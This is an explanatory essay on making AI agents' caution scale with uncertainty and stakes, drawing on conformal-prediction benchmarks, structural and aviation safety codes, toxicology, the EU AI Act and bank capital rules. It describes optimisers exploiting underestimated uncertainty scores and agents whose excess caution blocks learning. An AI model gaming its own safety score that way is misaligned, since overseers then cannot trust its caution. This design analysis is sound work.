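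*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction's coverage guarantee can in theory extend to any joint distribution of the data, including data that an agent collects for itself. The general version requires far too much computation to be practical, so the paper derives practical algorithms for particular kinds of distribution shift.

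### Recent tests under distribution shift

These problems matter because uncertainty scores do not reliably work well outside their training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. It compared a random split of the data, a mild shift in which the test cases were skewed towards one end of a variable such as temperature, and a hard shift, usually to values beyond the training range. The target coverage was 95 per cent for every method. The table shows five of the methods, with interval width given as a share of the outcome's full range.

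| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, mild shift | Worst subgroup, mild shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Conformal, constant width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal, scaled by a Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
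| Conformal, reweighted | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88, where it answered | 0.36 |

The reweighted method kept its coverage by declining to answer 85 per cent of the hard-shift cases.

The methods failed for different reasons. Those built on decision trees predict a constant outside the range of their training data. One was trained on buildings with up to 25 per cent glazing. At 40 per cent, it still predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, when the real figure was 25.4. Its prediction interval stayed just as narrow, and the intervals from this group of methods contained the true value between 2 and 4 per cent of the time.

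The deep ensemble was more useful because its intervals were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets, but they were too narrow overall. A larger κ might correct that, but finding it would take measurements from the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a correction fitted to the old conditions would transfer, and their tuning results give little reason to expect that it would. Improvements on the training conditions predicted improvements under mild shift but had almost no relation to performance under hard shift (a rank correlation of 0.04). Choosing the Gaussian process's kernel on the training data lowered the scaled conformal method's coverage from 1.00 to 0.54 on a dataset about ships and raised it from 0.25 to 0.72 on the one about buildings.

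Seven datasets are too few to show which method is best. Nobody optimised against the scores in these tests, and the results would probably be worse if an agent did.

Other recent tests also suggest that performance on familiar data is a poor guide to performance on shifted data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested deep ensembles of graph neural networks, which learn from networks of linked items. The members of an ensemble computed nearly the same function despite starting from different weights, and they kept agreeing under a shift in the data that increased their errors. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) found that several uncertainty scores for vision-language models stopped ranking errors reliably on shifted images, though a simple measure of conformity and the paper's own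 method mostly remained reliable.

Scores based on distance from the data have the same weakness as the embedding score for reward models. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) warn of this weakness in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, where they discuss a Gaussian process attached to a neural network that predicts airflow around cars.

### Caution that prevents its own correction

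An uncertainty score that is too high also causes a problem, though one that is harder to notice. The agent avoids the action and so never collects the data that would lower the score, like the penalised agent that never tried the second slot machine.

Suppose an action's true value is 1, its estimated value is 0.8 and u = 0.6. With κ = 2 its score is −0.4, so the agent does nothing. If each trial were as informative as all the earlier evidence, two trials would reduce u to 0.35 and raise the score to 0.11. But the agent never tries the action, so u stays at 0.6 however long the agent operates. Meanwhile it gathers more data on the actions it already takes, which makes this one look worse by comparison.

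If an agent overrates an action and takes it, the bad result enters the data and corrects the error, after whatever harm the mistake causes. Over time, most of the remaining errors are those of excessive caution, and the agent's record will contain few failures and none of the gains it missed.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares two ways of using uncertainty to rank actions. An offline learner subtracts uncertainty from an action's estimated value, while an online learner, which can tolerate mistakes, adds a multiple of it so that it tries the actions it knows least about. The same uncertainty score can serve both rules, but someone has to decide when the consequences of failure are small enough to switch from subtracting it to adding it.

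As with the thermometer that always reads high, more data of the usual kind does not necessarily help. In a Gaussian-process example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, increasing the ordinary records from 2 to 32 raised the epistemic uncertainty about an untried setting from 0.0115 to 0.0145. In the coin-flip example, a single observation from the untried setting would resolve the uncertainty, but a cautious agent collects only ordinary records.

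The loop can also end because the ensemble has collapsed. If longer training makes the networks agree about an action that nobody has tried, u falls without any new evidence, and the agent takes the action.

### Checking a claimed adaptive scheme

Published results often omit what a reader would need to judge whether a scheme's caution will hold up. These checks cover the failures above:

1. **Test the score on a policy that trained against it.** A good correlation on held-out data, or on policies trained without the penalty, says little about the actions that an optimiser will find. The useful figure is the error of the chosen actions compared with their scores.
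2. **Split the test data along the variable that will change in use**, such as speed, age or calendar time. Ask for the worst subgroup's coverage and the width of the intervals as well as the average coverage, since an interval twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes will cover everything.
3. **Look at ranking and scale separately.** If the score ranks errors well but is too low, a larger κ may help. If it doesn't rank them, no κ will.
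4. **Find out what the models share.** Members with the same data, architecture, pretraining or training targets can make the same mistakes, and a larger ensemble of the same kind won't reveal them.
5. **Keep related records together when calibrating.** On a dataset of jet engines, Lawal and colleagues found that mixing records from the same engine between training and calibration cut the constant-width conformal method's coverage on new engines from 0.96 to 0.90. For an agent, the equivalent is to keep whole episodes together.
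6. **Ask when calibration was last valid.** It should come from the current policy, or the developer should state how far the policy may move and what limits the resulting error.
7. **Compare with a fixed κ that had the same amount of tuning**, and ask for the workable range on several tasks. Trials in the real environment count as tuning.
8. **Ask what happens when the agent declines to act.** A person, a measurement or a safe default has to take over, and the frequency of these cases is part of the scheme's cost.

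## How do engineers and regulators scale caution to stakes?

An engineer who designs a bridge has much the same problem as the agents above. The estimates of load and strength may be wrong, and the cheapest design that looks safe on paper is often one whose strength someone has overestimated. Engineers therefore add a safety margin, and many of their rules now vary that margin with uncertainty and stakes.

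### One factor for a whole aircraft

The simplest margin is a *safety factor*, the strength of a part divided by the load its designer expects it to carry. For transport aircraft, the category that includes airliners, the US regulation *Factor of safety* (2010) requires a safety factor of 1.5 on the *limit load*, the highest load expected in service. A wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes must therefore be able to hold 150. The wording dates from a 1970 amendment and was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026.

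Other rules adjust the safety factor to uncertainty. *Special factors of safety*, which applies to smaller aeroplanes, requires an extra factor for any part whose design value is uncertain, that is likely to deteriorate before its normal replacement, or that varies because of how the factory makes or inspects it. When several factors apply to a part, the designer uses only the highest. Each factor depends on the inspection method and the share of parts the factory samples, so a manufacturer can use a smaller margin if it learns more about its parts.

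### The reliability index

Reliability-based design replaces the factor with a target for the probability of failure. Let R be the strength of a structure and E the effect of the load on it. The structure fails if g = R − E falls to zero or below. The *reliability index* is the mean of g divided by its standard deviation. If R and E are independent, with means μ_R and μ_E and standard deviations σ_R and σ_E, then

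β = (μ_R − μ_E)/√(σ_R² + σ_E²).

If g follows a bell curve, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. A structure meets its target when its estimated margin, μ_R − μ_E, is at least β times the combined standard deviation. This is the rule "estimated value − κ × u", with β in place of κ.

Here κ depends on the stakes. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, sort buildings into consequence classes. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of the standard on general principles, recommends a minimum reliability index for each class over 50 years.

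| Consequence class | Examples | Minimum index | Failure probability | Multiplier on loads | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1, low | Greenhouses, farm stores | 3.3 | About 1 in 2,100 | 0.9 | The designer |
| CC2, medium | Homes, offices | 3.8 | About 1 in 14,000 | 1.0 | Someone else in the same organisation |
| CC3, high | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | About 1 in 117,000 | 1.1 | Another organisation |

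A designer can also put a single part in a higher or lower class than the rest of the building.

### Uncertainty moves the margin more than stakes do

Suppose the load on a beam averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. If the beam's strength has a standard deviation of 15, the combined standard deviation is √(20² + 15²) = 25, so a reliability index of 3.8 requires a mean strength of 100 + 3.8 × 25 = 195. If the strength has a standard deviation of 48, the combined standard deviation is 52.

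| Target index | Mean strength needed, standard deviation 15 | Mean strength needed, standard deviation 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 182.5 | 271.6 |
| 3.8 | 195 | 297.6 |
| 4.3 | 207.5 | 323.6 |

The beam needs to be about 6 per cent stronger in a concert hall than in an office. Making it from the less predictable material adds 53 per cent to the strength it needs. A greenhouse beam made from that material has to be stronger than a concert hall beam made from the more predictable one. So a mistake about the standard deviation can matter much more than a mistake about the class.

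The example also shows that a plain safety factor doesn't account for how predictable a material's strength is. A beam with a mean strength of 195 has a factor of 1.95 relative to the mean load, whichever material it is made from. It fails about once in 14,000 cases with the predictable material and about once in 29 with the other.

Going up a class takes so little extra margin because the tails of a bell curve are thin. If engineers know the mean and standard deviation of g but not the shape of its distribution, the probability of failure could be as high as 1/(1 + β²). That is 6.5 per cent at an index of 3.8 and 5.1 per cent at 4.3. The reduction from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 117,000 therefore depends on an assumption about extreme cases, for which there are few data.

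BSI's text describes these probabilities as notional values for comparing designs, which need not match real failure rates. They also leave out human error, which has a large effect on how often structures fail. The standard addresses human error through supervision and inspection. For the highest class, it normally recommends such measures over the 1.1 multiplier, so higher stakes lead mainly to more checking and only slightly more material.

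### Where the targets come from

According to BSI, the factors in the Eurocodes were mainly calibrated to a long tradition of building. The usual factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as a building's own weight, and 1.50 for variable loads, such as wind and snow. On average, they give a reliability index of about 3.8.

The Eurocode's factor of 1.50 for every variable load is still a global setting. Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 'Eurocode'*, a presentation on the second generation of the standard, reports that when specialists optimised the factors, the one for permanent loads fell to 1.20, while the others rose to 1.60 for the weight of people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. The standard did not adopt these values. Formichi quotes three reasons for caution from the Joint Research Centre's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024): the theory behind the optimisation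 is open to question, the safety record shows no urgent need for change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching.

The new generation adds a class below CC1, for which designers may use other rules, and a class above CC3. National authorities set the target index, with 3.8 as the central reference value. In the UK, BSI will withdraw the first generation on 30 March 2028.

*Target Reliability*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), sets tentative targets by both the consequences of failure and the relative cost of making the structure safer. For moderate consequences, the target reliability index over one year is 4.4 where safety is cheap, 4.2 where its cost is normal and 3.3 where it is expensive. The guidance classifies consequences by adding the construction cost to the direct cost of a failure, then dividing the sum by the construction cost. If this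 ratio is above 10 and the cost of failure is also large in absolute terms, the guidance recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built.

JCSS also advises a lower target when uncertainty is very large, with a standard deviation above 40 per cent of the mean, as for many earthquake loads, because high reliability then becomes prohibitively expensive. If the load in the example has a standard deviation of 50 instead of 20, and the designer lowers the one-year index from 4.2 to 3.3, the required strength still rises from 205 to 272, but the accepted probability of failure is almost 40 times higher. An agent that subtracts κ × u with a fixed κ does not lower its target in this way. The JCSS approach suits a society that must build hospitals even in earthquake zones, but an AI agent can often decline to act.

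### Do plain factors cover unknown causes?

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure is the rational measure of safety and should replace the safety factor altogether. Strength and load both vary, so their ratio has a distribution, and no single value of it means much to an engineer. The beam supports this argument, since at the same safety factor it can fail once in 14,000 cases or once in 29.

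Philosophers of engineering object that a calculation can include only causes of failure that someone has thought of. Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson argue in *Principles of Engineering Safety* (2008) that measures such as safety reserves protect against uncertainty as well as risks with known probabilities. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) makes a similar point about hazards to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

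Suppose the known uncertainty in the beam is small, with load and strength each having a standard deviation of 5. An index of 3.8 then requires a mean strength of only 126.9, while a factor of 1.5 requires 150. Now suppose that an unforeseen form of corrosion removes a fifth of the strength. The beam designed to the index falls to 101.5 and fails about 42 per cent of the time. The beam designed to the factor falls to 120 and fails about once in 430 cases. The index gave the smaller margin because the known uncertainty was small, but that uncertainty did not include the corrosion. Bank regulators have a similar reason to put a floor under capital requirements that banks calculate with their own models.

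The fixed factor loses its advantage when the known uncertainty is larger. With the original standard deviations of 20 and 15, the index requires a mean strength of 195, and after the same corrosion the beam fails about once in 80 cases. A beam with a factor of 1.5 fails about 21 per cent of the time. Nobody derived 1.5 from the size of unknown causes, so whether it covers them is partly luck.

A safety factor also helps only against causes that act through load or strength. In 1968 a gas explosion in one flat of Ronan Point, a London tower block, blew out a wall panel that supported the floors above, and a corner of the building collapsed. The new Eurocode covers such cases with a separate requirement for *robustness*, the ability to survive an unforeseen event without damage out of proportion to its cause. Vrouwenvelder, who worked on the theory behind the codes, writes in *Reliability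 based structural design* (2014) that a Bayesian analysis should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that engineers still add robustness and quality assurance.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but in most applications it cannot supply an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain essential for dangers that have no meaningful probabilities. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, argue that safety factor rules are methods for making a decision from incomplete data, not definitions of the right decision. On that view, whether designers get good results with a factor of 1.5 matters more than whether the number can be derived.

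### Toxicology: a factor for each gap in the data

Toxicologists rarely have a distribution to work with, because nobody may test poisons on people until harm appears. They start from the highest dose that caused no observed harm in an animal study and divide it by an *uncertainty factor* for each thing they do not know. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described five gaps in *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002):

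- people may be more sensitive than the test animals;
- some people are more sensitive than others;
- the study may have been too short to show the effects of lifelong exposure;
- every dose tested may have caused some harm, so that a harmless one is unknown;
- whole kinds of study may be missing, such as studies of effects on development.

Each factor is 10 by default. Better data can reduce it to 3, about half of 10 on a logarithmic scale, or to 1. Suppose the highest harmless dose in rats was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The first two factors bring the limit to 0.5. If the study was also too short, another factor of 10 reduces it to 0.05, and a factor of 3 for missing studies reduces it to about 0.017. The total factor is 3,000.

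Multiplying safety factors compounds the caution, as happens when an agent applies a risk measure at every step. Suppose that each factor of 10 is just large enough to cover 95 per cent of chemicals, and that the true corrections for each gap are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale centred on 1. A total factor of 100 would then cover 95 per cent of chemicals with four gaps, but multiplying the four factors gives 10,000. The aircraft rule avoids this by using only the highest special factor, though this may be too lenient for a part with several independent weaknesses.

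The EPA's review recommended that the agency cap the total uncertainty factor at 3,000 and avoid setting a limit at all when four or more gaps in knowledge each need the full factor of 10. In those cases the agency would abstain instead of setting a more cautious limit, and would have to find better data or another basis for its decision.

These factors mainly reflect missing knowledge, so a chemical that irritates the skin may get the same total factor as one that damages the liver if their studies have the same gaps.

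### Aviation: a probability limit for each severity

Besides its rules on structural strength, aviation has safety rules that depend almost entirely on stakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classifies each way an airliner's systems can fail by its effect, and limits the average probability per flight hour accordingly.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
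|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The strictest limit dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents occurred about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each one a hundredth of the allowance, or one per billion flight hours. A modern aircraft with 1,000 could meet the limit for each failure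 and still have a total ten times the original allowance. The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed under them have had an acceptable record, and it notes that they are not targets for the accident rate.

No test could confirm a failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take over 300 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers therefore estimate it by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. Two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would, if independent, fail together about once in 10 billion. But if 1 per cent of failures come from something that disables both, such as a shared software error, the rate is about one in 10 million, 100 times the limit. Ensembles of AI models have the same weakness when their members make the same mistake.

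Besides its probability target, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely the failure is, and it expects designers to look for common causes of failure. Its list of design techniques also includes margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions", which are the kind of simple safety factors that Doorn and Hansson defend.

### Tiered rules for artificial intelligence

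The European Union's AI Act (2024) also sets tiers, mostly according to what an AI system is for.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, some kinds of manipulation | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High-risk | Screening job applicants, credit scoring, safety parts of machinery | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, an assessment before sale |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to learn that they are dealing with AI |
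| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost none specific to AI |

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because they have no single use to classify. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold ten times higher.

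Most of the rules for the high-risk tier have yet to take effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The listed uses would otherwise have come under the rules in August 2026.

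AI developers also use tiers, based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, such as the deaths of thousands of people, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

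The Eurocode assigns each consequence class a target reliability index, and the FAA assigns each severity class a probability. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's remaining risk to be "acceptable" but gives no number. The system's tier determines which procedures the company must follow, and the company still has to decide how cautious the system should be.

### Jumps at the boundaries

Sorting failures into tiers can put similar cases under different limits and very different cases under the same limit. In its guidance, the FAA counts two deaths as "multiple fatalities". A failure that would kill one passenger may therefore be classed as hazardous, with a probability limit of one in 10 million, while a failure that would kill two is catastrophic, with a limit 100 times stricter. That stricter limit also applies to a failure that would kill 300.

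An expected-utility rule would have no such jump. If it allowed one death per 10 million flight hours from each kind of failure, it would limit a failure that kills two people to one in 20 million hours, and one that kills 300 to one in 3 billion. The catastrophic class is 50 times as strict as that rule at two deaths and a third as strict at 300. But the rule needs an estimate of the deaths from every failure, and a disagreement over whether a failure would kill 100 or 200 people would change its limit. A rough estimate can be enough to place a failure in a broad class, and according to Vrouwenvelder's *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, most structural codes start from a rough assessment of the consequences.

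Training compute is also only loosely related to danger, and the relation changes over time. The presumption applies to a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations but not to one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵, though their abilities may be almost the same. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model trained two years later could match one at the threshold with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and designate a model below it, so officials can correct such mismatches if they notice them.

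### Who assigns the tier, and what they gain

The manufacturer usually makes the first classification, since it knows the product best. That classification depends partly on assumptions about how people will respond to a failure. For example, a failure that pilots correct within seconds only adds to their work and may count as major, but the same failure may destroy the aircraft if they don't correct it in time. The maximum allowed probabilities for these two outcomes differ by a factor of 10,000.

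Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots' responses did not match what Boeing had assumed in its hazard assessments. FAA guidance had allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to make them. Boeing had used that guidance, according to a separate NTSB report, so the error could occur without anyone breaking the rules. The FAA's 2024 guidance, which followed an instruction from Congress, puts more emphasis on documenting failures and how long pilots take to respond.

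AI rules also leave much of this judgement to the company. Under the AI Act, a system on the high-risk list can leave the tier if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning, and authorities can overrule it. Systems that profile people cannot use this exception. Outsiders have even less control over the thresholds developers set for themselves. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups to cause harm, but concluded that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That judgement may be right, but Anthropic would have borne the burden of the stricter tier if it had decided otherwise.

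The more the requirements increase from one risk class to the next, the more a company gains by staying in the lower class. Suppose that high-risk duties cost a firm €400,000, and that authorities catch one in twenty wrongly classified systems and fine the firm responsible €2 million. The expected fine is €100,000, so a firm that cares only about money saves €300,000 on average by choosing the lower class. To remove the incentive, authorities would have to catch one in five or raise the fine to €8 million. A designer using the Eurocodes has much less to gain, because moving up or down one class changes the loads by only about 10 per cent.

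A company can also weaken what a tier requires instead of avoiding the tier. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. By contrast, a structural engineer cannot change the target reliability index for a concert hall halfway through the design, because a national authority sets it.

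Some rules start from a strict setting and relax it if the data allow. For pesticide residues in food, a 1996 US law adds another tenfold safety margin to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. This gives a manufacturer that wants a looser limit a reason to run the missing studies.

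## Should a fixed floor lie beneath an adaptive margin?

The 1.5 safety factor for aircraft is a *floor*, a minimum level of restraint that applies whatever an uncertainty score says. A designer can put one beneath an adaptive margin κ × u, so that some caution remains when u is much too low. There are three common ways to do this:

- **The larger of the two.** The agent deducts f or κu, whichever is greater, where f is a fixed amount.
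- **The sum.** The agent deducts f + κu.
- **A hard limit in other units.** The agent deducts κu as before, but it may not take certain actions at all, for example those in a forbidden set or those that cause more than a set amount of irreversible change.

With the same f and κ, the sum is at least as strict as the larger of f and κu, and at most twice as strict. The two rules differ most, proportionally, when f and κu are similar. When κu is large, the larger-of rule sets the margin at κu, while the sum still adds f.

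### The two actions again

In the worked example at the start, with κ = 3, the agent took the familiar, good action and rejected the novel, bad one. Now suppose the estimator wrongly gives the novel action an error of 0.1 instead of 1.0. The table shows each action's net gain (its estimated gain minus the deduction). The agent takes any action with a net gain above zero.

| Action | Estimated gain | u | 3u only | Larger of 0.45 and 3u | 0.45 + 3u | Larger of 1.5 and 3u |
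|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, good | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −1.0 |
| Novel, bad, u correct | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.95 | −1.5 |
| Novel, bad, u too low | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Novel, bad, smaller gain, u too low | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.35 | −1.1 |

Without a floor, the agent takes the missed action. A floor of 1.5 stops it but also stops the familiar action. A floor of 0.45 allows the familiar action but stops a missed novel action only if its estimated gain is smaller, such as 0.4. It also reduces the familiar action's net gain from 0.2 to 0.05. The familiar action would still yield its full 0.5, but the agent would refuse it if its estimated gain fell to 0.44.

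A floor in the same units as the gain brings back the drawback of the global setting. It can catch only misses whose estimated gains are smaller than those of the good actions, and a strong optimiser tends to find misses whose estimated gains are at least as large.

The sum leaves even less room for a fixed part, which can be only 0.15 if the familiar action keeps a net gain of 0.05. If an ensemble collapsed and u fell to zero for the bad action, whose gain is 0.4, the sum would deduct 0.15 and the agent would take the action. The larger-of rule would deduct 0.45, so the agent would not take it. The sum is stricter where u is only somewhat too low. At u = 0.2, it deducts 0.75 and the larger-of rule deducts 0.6.

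A hard limit applies regardless of the estimated gain. Suppose the designer can measure how much of the environment an action changes irreversibly, and the figure is 1 per cent for the familiar action and 40 per cent for the novel one. A cap of 5 per cent stops the novel action whether its estimated gain is 1.5 or 150, and it doesn't affect the familiar action. But the agent also refuses good actions that exceed the cap, however reliable their estimates are, and the cap adds no scrutiny to bad actions below it.

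This works because the estimator that produced u does not also measure irreversible change. If one neural network predicted both, it could get both wrong for the same action. The safe-exploration method LoSBO is protected in the same way. It relies on a slope limit for safety, so an error in its Gaussian process cannot make a trial unsafe.

### A floor that shrinks as data accumulate

Independent information can also support a floor in the same units as the reward. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a theoretical paper, gives an example. It assumes that there are few enough states and actions to count, and that each reward is between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). In each Bellman update it deducts

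min{ max{ √(cL × Var/n), 2cL/((1 − γ)n) }, 1/(1 − γ) } + 5/N.

Here n is the number of records of the action in that state and N is the size of the whole dataset. Var is the variance of the estimated value of the next state across those n records, c is a constant, and L is a logarithm that grows slowly with N and with the required confidence.

The first term inside the maximum, the adaptive margin, can be far too small when records are few. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an action usually leads to a state worth 100, but 1 per cent of the time to one worth nothing. With 20 records, there is an 82 per cent chance that all of them show the good outcome. The variance and the adaptive margin are then both zero, though the estimate is about 1 too high. The second term depends only on the number of records and the known range of returns. Ignoring c, L and the factor of 2, it is 100/20 = 5, which is larger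 than the error.

With 2,000 records, the second term falls to 0.05, and the margin based on the true variance, about 0.22, becomes the larger of the two. The floor falls in proportion to 1/n and the margin only in proportion to 1/√n, so the floor has little effect when data are plentiful. A penalty that ignored the variance would still be about 2.2.

The outer minimum caps the deduction at the largest possible return, and the 5/N covers small errors such as those from stopping the calculation early. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same penalty, which takes the larger of the two main terms, and a version that adds them. It explains that the method with the first version needs close to the fewest records any method could need, whereas a method whose penalty omits the variance generally needs more.

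The 2022 paper proves that c = 144 is sufficient, but this value is too large for practical use. With a million records and a confidence parameter of 1 per cent, any action with fewer than about 6,600 records would get the maximum deduction. A user would probably choose a smaller c by trial and error. The count protects against unlucky samples but not against changes in the environment after data collection.

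### When banks estimate their own risk

Bank regulation is evidence of what happens when the party that pays for caution also produces the uncertainty score. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with *capital*, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, sets the international standards.

Its 1988 rules, Basel I, sorted assets into a few groups with fixed *risk weights*. Regulators multiplied each asset's value by its weight and required capital in proportion to the total. Most company loans had a weight of 100 per cent, so a loan to a very safe firm needed as much capital as one to a shaky firm, which penalised banks for holding safe loans.

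Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let large banks use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula converted the estimate into a risk weight. Supervisors had to approve the models first, one portfolio at a time, so for some years two banks could both estimate the same firm's default probability while only one of them used its estimate to calculate its required capital.

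Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this difference to test the models on German loan data up to 2012. For the same firm in the same year, estimated default probabilities were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected required capital, which made the requirement 12.5 to 17.5 per cent lower. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. The estimates that did not affect capital did not have this downward bias.

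The banks also charged higher interest rates on loans under the new system, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. The problem was worse for loans made after the reform, so banks did not simply lower their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

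Multiplying every bank's risk weights by the same number would not have fixed this, because the errors were uneven. They were largest for the safest-looking borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital, and for banks that were short of capital. They were also larger where regulators let banks estimate more of the inputs. A multiplier large enough for these cases would have required too much capital from banks with accurate models.

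Behn and colleagues acknowledge other possible interpretations, but in all of them the reform made banks less able to absorb shocks. They do not weigh this against possible benefits, such as the additional lending by banks that used the models.

### The leverage ratio and the output floor

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee added two backstops to the model-based requirement. The *leverage ratio* requires a bank to hold capital of at least 3 per cent of its total exposure, with no adjustment for risk. The *output floor* keeps a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of what they would be under the standard weights set by regulators. A bank has to meet the strictest of the resulting requirements, so this is a larger-of rule.

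The table shows how they interact for three imaginary banks, each with €100 billion of a single kind of asset. It assumes a requirement of 8.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, a standard weight of 100 per cent for company loans and a weight of zero for government bonds.

| Assets | Required by the bank's model | Required by the output floor | Required by the leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans, model weight 80% | €6.8bn | €6.2bn | €3.0bn |
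| Company loans, model weight 40% | €3.4bn | €6.2bn | €3.0bn |
| Government bonds | 0 | 0 | €3.0bn |

If the first bank's correct weight were 95 per cent, it should hold €8.1 billion. It would be about 16 per cent short, a gap of the size found in Germany, and neither backstop would have any effect. The output floor takes effect only when an error brings the total below it, much as the floor of 0.45 caught only the smaller miss.

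If the second bank's model is right, the output floor makes it hold €2.8 billion more than its risk warrants, which partly restores the distortion that Basel II was meant to remove. The third bank shows why there are two backstops. The output floor relies on the regulators' weights, so it offers no protection where those weights are too low. The leverage ratio uses no estimate of risk. But it determines a bank's capital when the bank's average weight is below about 35 per cent, and the bank can then swap some safe assets for riskier ones without needing more capital.

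Economists also disagree about how the newer rules affect honest reporting of risk. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) studies how to combine capital requirements with penalties so that banks report their risk truthfully. Its data suggest that existing penalties give banks little reason to improve their models and encourage them to understate risk. But its theoretical model suggests that recent Basel revisions may make truthful reporting harder. One possible reason is that a bank whose modeled requirement is already below the output floor saves no capital by making its model more accurate.

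The overall effect on capital is modest. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) estimates the impact of the full rules from data that 150 banks submitted for June 2025. The output floor adds 3.6 per cent to the smaller banks' required core capital, but the full rules raise it by only 0.8 per cent, partly because the leverage ratio adds less once the risk-based requirement is higher. For large international banks, the full rules raise required core capital by 1.7 per cent, mainly because of new rules for trading risk. These estimates assume that banks do not change their behaviour.

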